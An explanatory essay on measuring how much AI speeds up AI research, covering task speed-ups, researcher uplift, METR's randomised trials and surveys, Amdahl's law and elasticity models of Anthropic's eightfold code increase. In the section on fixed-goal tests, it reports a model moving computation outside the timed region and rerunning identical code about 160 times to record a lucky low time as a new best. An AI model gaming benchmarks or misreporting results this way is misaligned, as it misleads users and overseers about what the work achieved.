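# Telling faster AI research apart from faster work on narrow tasks

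## Task speed-ups, researcher output and the pace of AI progress

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, through tasks such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now use their own models for much of this work, especially coding. Faster coding may not make AI as a whole improve faster, because a new model also depends on computing power, the time experiments take and people's judgement about what to try next, none of which has to speed up when coding does.

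Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day (adding finished changes to the shared codebase) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the company says that its overall pace of progress has not doubled. In the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model falls short of the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and is not close to substituting for its research staff.

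Both statements can be true. Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code is also only one part of what goes into a model. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts increasingly limit the overall speed, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck.

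### How a laboratory makes a better model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code that prepares the data and trains on it. The laboratory then trains small models with and without the change and compares them. Someone has to decide whether the difference is real and whether it will hold at a larger scale. Changes that pass go into a large training run along with many others, and the laboratory checks the new model's abilities, faults and safety before release. When any stage goes wrong, people go back to an earlier one. Anthropic describes most AI progress as a similar incremental process of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

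Coming up with ideas, interpreting results and choosing what to do next depend mainly on people. Experiments and training runs depend mainly on computing power, or compute, and checking needs both people and compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

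Coding, which used to need mainly people, is the step that has changed most. AI agents, models that work through a task with tools and little supervision, now write much of the code. These agents also need chips, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Judgement has changed less. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

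### Five quantities

People who argue about whether AI is speeding up AI research often mean different things by "speeding up". Five quantities need separate names.

- Task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. Anthropic describes an engineer who pointed Claude at a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and had a confirmed fix in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two to three days, so the speed-up was roughly eight- to twelvefold, counting eight-hour days.
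- Researcher uplift is how many times more useful research output a person produces with AI, over the whole job and with the same compute. It includes the hours in which the AI is no help.
- Research effort is the combined input to AI research: human labour, AI labour and experimental compute, meaning the compute that goes on trying out ideas. A laboratory can raise it by hiring, by running more agents or by buying chips.
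- Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If better methods let a laboratory train an equally good model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. On one simple measure, matching the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text, Cunningham and colleagues put the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700.
- Pace of progress is how much AI capabilities improve per year, from all causes together.

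The eightfold increase is in the amount of code merged per engineer, which is not a measure of task speed-up, researcher output or the pace of AI progress. That amount can rise because each task goes faster, because the code is wordier, or because staff now do chores they would once have left undone.

### Elasticities and capability scores

Elasticity determines how much of a gain in one quantity passes to the next. It is the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1% and other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more output per researcher adds 0.5% to research effort, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling every researcher's output adds about 41% to research effort, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

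The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another. One programmer can replace another almost perfectly, but a programmer cannot replace chips, so a laboratory whose chips are all busy gains little by hiring more programmers. When substitution is this hard, the scarcer input limits output. The elasticity of output with respect to an input can therefore change, and it tends to shrink as that input becomes plentiful.

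The far end of the chain needs a measure of capability. Single benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) serve badly, because models go from failing nearly all of a test to passing nearly all of it within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 benchmarks together on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

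score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness with which scores climb on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they never sat the same test.

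The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which only the differences between scores are meaningful. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. A single score doesn't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

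A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself spends on them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. The tasks ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a script from a list of file names takes a person 3 seconds, for example, while speeding up a financial testing program with custom chip-level code takes 8 hours. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. Anthropic reports that METR, the research organisation behind the measure, has since put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest horizon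 METR's tasks can measure.

The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. But both scales measure only how capable models have become, so neither shows whether a rise came from AI-assisted research or from buying more chips.

### From one end of the chain to the other

When AI speeds up individual tasks, researchers produce more, which adds to research effort. More effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to raise capabilities. The pace of progress is the yearly gain in capabilities. Almost every step also depends on something other than AI help.

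A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the losses. The example takes the eightfold code figure at face value, as an eightfold speed-up on coding tasks. It assumes that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, that the elasticity of research effort to researcher output is 0.5, and that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to research effort. The other figures are from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect: algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year (4.5 here), and the capabilities index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency times compute. The starting pace is then 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 17 points a year.

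| Quantity | Without AI tools | With AI tools | Where the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on coding tasks | 1 | 8 | |
| Researcher uplift | 1 | 1.8 | Half of the job is not coding |
| Research effort | 1 | 1.3 | Experimental compute is unchanged |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 4.3-fold | No loss, by assumption |
| Pace of progress, in index points a year | 17 | 19 | Training compute grows no faster than before |

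An eightfold speed-up in coding therefore raises the pace of AI progress by about 14%. The assumptions are round numbers, and changing them changes the result. Some estimates have algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make the rise 20%. An elasticity of 1 instead of 0.5 would make it 33%. If coding were the researcher's entire job, the rise would be 77%, still less than a doubling. The calculation also leaves out agents that can do research unsupervised, which would increase the gain by adding their own labour to the help they give people.

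### A faster pace, an accelerating pace and full automation

The table covers only one pass through the chain, but the chain is a loop because a more capable model is a better research tool. The pace of AI progress depends heavily on what happens on later passes.

If AI tools raise the imaginary laboratory's pace from 17 points a year to 19 and it stays there, the pace has risen once. That counts as AI-attributable acceleration, a rise that would not have happened without AI help. The rise may not last, because a one-time boost to research effort raises the pace only temporarily when each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

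A pace of progress that goes from 17 to 19, 22 and then 27 is rising, but perhaps only because the company keeps hiring and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. People may still do some of the work, but their number doesn't have to grow.

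Full automation describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A laboratory whose AI could match its researchers at equal cost might still employ them because of regulation or slow adoption. It could also replace all of them and see progress slow down, if chips ran short or good ideas became hard enough to find. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that in their models it might not, for these reasons.

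Automation also has degrees. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. A laboratory at adequacy might run far slower without its staff, so the first fully automated research could be worse than research that still involves people.

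Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* observe in a METR note that some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to full autonomy. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says "we are not there yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project, defines it as a compounding feedback loop and holds that it is already emerging inside AI companies. The two organisations could agree on every fact about those companies and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently.

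Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its essay, has used the term both ways. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that the technical literature uses words such as "self-refine" and "self-play" for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

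Forecasters have a practical reason to distinguish faster AI research from faster work on narrow tasks. Anyone who mistook an eightfold increase in code for an eightfold increase in the pace of AI progress would expect a year's worth of progress every six or seven weeks. A one-time 14% increase in pace would bring a milestone seven years away forward by about ten months. If the acceleration sustains itself, the time saved grows with the distance of the milestone, so forecasters can't shorten every timeline by the same proportion. According to the METR note, METR studies the subject because it assesses the risks of frontier AI and needs to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

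Companies have written the distinction into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, includes a capability threshold for automated AI research. When Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5, it considered both whether the model could substitute for its researchers and whether it had caused a dramatic acceleration. A threshold set at twice the merged code would have been crossed long ago, but a laboratory could double its pace of research without reaching one set only at full automation.

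## How speed-ups on single tasks are measured

A task speed-up compares how long a task takes with AI and without it, but nobody can observe both times for the same task. A developer who has fixed a bug with AI cannot go back and fix it for the first time without AI, so the other time must be estimated. Randomised trials use similar tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, while surveys use the respondent's own guess. Companies also publish results from tests with a fixed goal, which measure how good a result is, though people often mistake them for measures of time saved.

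### Randomised trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible, and found a 56% speed-up. Everyone did the same task, so their times can be compared directly. But a basic web server isn't much like most software work, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other researchers studied real work and counted lines of code or finished changes, which rose by 14–51% with AI. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI-written code may be wordier or people may split the same work into smaller pieces.

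*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that avoids both problems. The researchers recruited 16 developers and asked each to list real bugs and features to work on in a project they already contributed to. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces couldn't be mistaken for extra output.

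The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

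so a negative S means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, S came out at +19%. The developers were slower with AI. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.) As a task speed-up, this is 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84.

The developers misjudged how AI affected their working time. Before the trial they expected AI to cut it by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outsiders did worse, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), so they weren't generally bad at judging time.

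Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make a slower task feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

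Developers also produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work on the tasks where AI was allowed. Measured by lines of code, they would have seemed much more productive, even though the tasks took longer. Some of the imaginary laboratory's eightfold rise in merged code could be extra lines of this kind.

A trial like this has its own biases. It measures the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it, because developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to. They used none in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers labelled. Developers also reported their own completion times. Finally, people who relied heavily on AI may have avoided a study that made them give it up for half of their tasks, though the researchers could neither confirm nor rule this out.

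The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. The sample was small, the models are long out of date, and the developers knew their huge codebases very well, which made it harder for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result was compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed matters more today, because so much of the later evidence depends on people's perceptions.

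### Why METR changed its trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published its estimates from the trial in February and said they were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speed-up |
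|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, so neither rules out that AI made no difference. METR was more worried about who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers were turning the study down because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

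A developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time to 1.8 hours on six of them and to half an hour on the other four. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 12.8 hours with it, a saving of 36%. If the developer is unwilling to do the last four by hand and keeps them out of the study, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. Even a fair coin toss can't correct this underestimate, because randomisation only balances the tasks that enter the trial.

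Some problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the long ones, the recorded no-AI times would be too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Timing also became harder, since a developer who starts an agent and works on something else until it finishes has no obvious time to record. A few developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time may not have produced equally good work.

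METR thinks its new estimates probably understate the speed-up from AI, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. Developers' reluctance to take part may also have been partly about money, because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, treats the reluctance to give up AI as one sign that it was helping a good deal. The reluctance is some evidence of a large speed-up, but people can dislike giving up a tool for reasons other than speed. Most developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though it had come with a slowdown.

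METR has listed several ways to continue, each with a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they would cost more. METR could set everyone the same task, as in the Copilot trial, but the task might not resemble real work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI and require more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of how developers use AI, and tests of what agents can do alone. The usage records cover far more work than any trial, but the people who choose to use AI, and the tasks they choose to use it on, may differ from the rest.

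The difficulty is likely to grow as models improve. If a job takes an hour with AI and a week without it, someone has to do the week of work, and be paid for it, before a trial can measure the difference.

### Asking people how much faster they are

A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It can also cover many kinds of work, and a company can easily run one on its own staff. But respondents have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

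Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The survey asked about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI), which is closer to task speed-up, and separately about the value of their work, which is closer to researcher uplift. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the questions about value. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger, partly because people with AI take on extra tasks that matter less. METR has shown separately that this can make measures of uplift differ widely.

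Respondents answered three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver something as valuable as last month's output, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have produced half of the value, but the answers weren't consistent in this way. So some of the range from 1.4 to 2 comes from how the questions were worded.

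Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 falls in the middle of the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the recalled figure for March 2025 fits what developers believed that year much better than it fits the times the trial measured.

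METR acknowledges that only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and that many other participants came from its staff's own networks. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group it looked at. They may have known about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, they may have corrected too much, or their work may be different. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public output, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

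Anthropic reported a higher figure from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic says this refers to the kinds of projects respondents would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra tasks that inflate speed estimates. It still expects the true figure to have been somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. But it finds the overall claim plausible and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

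The poll first drew attention through the model's system card (April 2026), where Anthropic reported widely spread answers with a geometric mean of around four. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected that readers couldn't tell what the number meant. It could mean that AI was worth as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as much as having four times as many employees. The second is a much smaller benefit, because adding people doesn't proportionally speed up work whose steps depend on each other. The number could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Respondents might even have been thinking of the share of work that AI does, but a model can write 90% of the code without making anybody ten times faster.

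The post's own low-confidence guess, on the first of these definitions, was about 1.55. Both sides are estimating from experience rather than measuring, so this guess can't settle what Anthropic's true figure was. They may also be estimating different things. But the objection about definitions is sound, and better questions could address it fairly easily. Redwood Research would like people who understand the different definitions to answer a survey run by an outside body. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more grounded view than the person using the tool.

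Accounts of single tasks have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes are real work, but any speed-up calculated from the four years depends on the engineer's guess.

There is no standard correction for survey estimates of speed-up. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, a slowdown, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 would reduce the 2 in METR's survey to 1.3 and the 4 in Anthropic's poll to 2.7. But that correction comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same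 measure. The error may have shrunk as people gained experience, or grown because so many have stopped working without AI and have nothing recent to compare with.

Companies use these surveys to assess their models as well as to publicize them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge how far Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research.

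### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster on average. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached a speed-up of 16.5 times, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 34 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

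The 52 means that the finished code runs 52 times as fast as the original. It doesn't measure how long anyone worked. A task speed-up compares how long a person and a model each take to reach the same result. If a person took six hours to reach a fourfold improvement and Claude took half an hour, the task speed-up would be 12, even if Claude later reached 52.

The measured speed-up also depends on the starting code. Slow code leaves more room for improvement than a large company's real training code, which engineers may have already tuned for months. Anthropic therefore says that nobody should read the result as a real-world training speed-up, and that the useful comparisons are between models, or between a model and a person, on the same starting code. These comparisons show a very large improvement in under a year at one well-defined kind of research work.

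A model can also improve its measured time without making the program faster. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a part of the program that the timer didn't cover, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded those attempts and had people check the best remaining ones. In separate optimisation work for a user, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually low time as its new best, although the code was no faster.

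Time horizons measure capability, so they don't show time saved either. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and a model succeeds on half of its attempts. Writing the instructions and checking the result take two hours in total, and when the model fails, the person has to do the whole task by hand. The person then spends an average of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours, so the speed-up is only 1.33. If instructions and checking take four hours, there is no speed-up.

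METR's 2025 trial is an example of this difference. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own in several of the trial's projects, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation or break the project's style rules. The developers in the trial had access to the same model and were slower with it. A model could do well on a test without saving the developers time, because their projects required much more than code that basically worked.

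### What a good measurement would establish

Suppose a future trial avoids these problems and finds that staff at the imaginary laboratory finish coding tasks eight times faster with AI. That result would show that AI caused the speed-up, and roughly how large it was for those people on those tasks. It would be much better evidence than an eightfold increase in merged code, and it would justify the first row of the earlier table.

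A trial of single tasks can't show how much of a researcher's week the speed-up applies to, or whether the hours saved went into useful research. METR's trials covered programming tasks that a developer could write down in advance, and in the 2025 trial developers had to split up any task that would take more than two hours. METR adds that even a perfect measure of the value each person gains from AI would be only a proxy for AI's effect on AI progress, because it would miss changes in how a company organises its work and any research that AI does on its own.

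## From faster coding to more research per person

How much a faster task adds to a person's output depends on how much of the job the task used to fill. Amdahl's law gives the answer when everything else stays the same. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the job as a whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a researcher at the imaginary laboratory spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, the 20 hours shrink to 2.5, and the same week's work takes 22.5 hours. That is a gain of 1.78, which the earlier table rounded to 1.8. If coding became instant, the other 20 hours would remain, so output could at most double. A researcher who codes for a fifth of the week could gain at most 25%.

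The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If a researcher spent half their time coding and coding became instant, they could do two weeks' worth of their old work in one week, so they would produce at most twice as much code. For code to rise eightfold with the same mix of work, coding must have taken up at least seven-eighths of the job. Few research jobs involve that much coding, so either Anthropic's staff have shifted towards work that needs more code, or much of the new code does less than the old code did.

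### Share of tasks, productivity and bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones gives a more general model of how AI affects research. He treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines carry out on a fixed budget. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, meaning how much slow work on one task holds back research as a whole.

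How much slow tasks limit overall productivity depends on the kind of average used to combine the tasks. In an ordinary average, a huge improvement at one task makes up for slow work elsewhere, but in a harmonic mean, which averages the inverses, the slow tasks dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at a productivity of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 1 ÷ (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 2, the same limit as in Amdahl's law.

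An earlier study that Jones co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, put the median field close to the harmonic mean. It compared people rather than machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also gives an example from his own field, economics. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

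A laboratory can also raise the limit by moving its money to the tasks where it helps most. Suppose machines take a third of the research budget and become infinitely productive. The laboratory can then spend that third on the remaining tasks, which gives them 1.5 times the money. The machines' tasks also stop slowing the rest, which multiplies progress by another 1.5. Progress per dollar rises 2.25-fold, and better machines could not raise it further. The limit would be fourfold if such machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, and 225-fold if they took over 90%.

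Real machines aren't infinitely productive, so actual gains would be smaller. Speeding up more kinds of work soon matters more than speeding up one kind further. For the researcher with the 40-hour week, raising the coding speed-up from eightfold to fiftyfold would raise the overall gain from 1.78 times to 1.96 times. Keeping coding at eightfold and making everything else 25% faster would raise it to 2.16 times.

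### When cheaper code changes what people do

People rarely keep the same mix of work after part of it becomes faster, so the question "how much more productive are you?" is ambiguous. METR separates three possible answers. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI lets someone do a typical day's work from before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster AI makes the work they choose to do once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth with AI, and it is the closest of the three to researcher uplift.

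In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request (a set of code changes that others review before it joins the shared codebase). Without AI, the engineer writes four of each a day. AI then halves the time it takes to write a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they now write four documents and eight pull requests a day.

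The old day's work took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value lies between these two figures. If a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

Measuring the gain on an engineer's old tasks understates it, because this leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that has become faster. Using the new tasks overstates it, because they include work that the engineer wouldn't have thought worth doing when it took longer. Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper and a fixed basket of goods no longer matches what they buy.

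The gap widens quickly as the speed-up grows. METR also works through a fivefold speed-up, and the same rule gives the figures for an eightfold one.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.5 |

An engineer in the bottom row could truthfully claim to be 1.78, 2.83 or 4.5 times as productive. Amdahl's law gives the lowest figure because it holds the old mix of work fixed. The highest comes from asking how long this month's work would have taken without AI.

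METR calls work "Cadillac tasks" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and it is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Claude's 800 error fixes may be an example, since Anthropic lists them among the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If the fixes would have taken four years without AI, as the engineer guessed, the uplift on that task was enormous, but its value could still be modest.

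The order of the three measures depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial didn't know. People who overrate AI's help may spend more time on work where it helps little, and METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the order.

People can also switch tasks within a single category. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude's chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They reasoned that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%. But the 80% figure comes from tasks people chose to give Claude, and METR doubts that it holds for other tasks in the same categories. Coding is also a broad category, so an eightfold speed-up on the coding that staff now choose to do with AI needn't apply to all the coding they did before.

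### What the code figures count

Anthropic reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. The figure began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

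The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who has merged code in the previous twelve months, so it can change when the mix of contributors changes. A few very prolific people could also raise it without the median engineer producing eight times as much.

Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. The 80% figure probably leaves out some of Claude's work. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything they used to merge, and they are unlikely to be typing more than they did in 2024. Anthropic says that the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that its records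 of what Claude wrote are incomplete.

As Redwood Research pointed out, the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up coding. For *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million sets of changes by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised developers' code output by only 3.6%.

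### Estimating researcher uplift from eight times the code

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff must be producing if they produce eight times as much code. His starting point is a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. He sets β at a half, assumes that every line is as useful as before, and assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code. Researcher uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

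This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, which means that people go on spending half of their time coding however fast it becomes. The true elasticity could be different. If code is of little use without more of the other work, people will move their time away from coding. If it can replace other work, they will do more of it. Kwa therefore lets the elasticity, σ, vary:

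U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

Here U is researcher uplift, g is how many times more code a person writes per hour of coding, and M is how many times more code they write in total, which is 8. For each σ, only one value of g gives M = 8, and that value determines U.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
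|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The answer barely changes because two effects offset each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, staff spend little time coding, so they must code 23 times faster to produce so much code, and they put the hours they save into other work. At an elasticity of 2, they code for most of the week, so coding 4.8 times faster is enough. Extra code is more valuable in that case, but each hour of coding produces less of it than at 0.5.

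The close match is partly luck, because the two effects cancel best when code has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's 8-fold increase. If Anthropic's code had risen 64-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17 at an elasticity of 2.

If the elasticity were zero, code and other work would be perfect complements. Extra code would be useless without a matching amount of other work, so nobody would have reason to write more than twice as much code, even if coding were instant. An eightfold rise in code rules this out, provided that staff write the code because it is useful. Very low elasticities are also hard to believe, because they require enormous speed-ups and researchers who spend hardly any time coding. Kwa considers 0.5 a reasonable minimum. Records of how Anthropic's staff spend their time could narrow the range.

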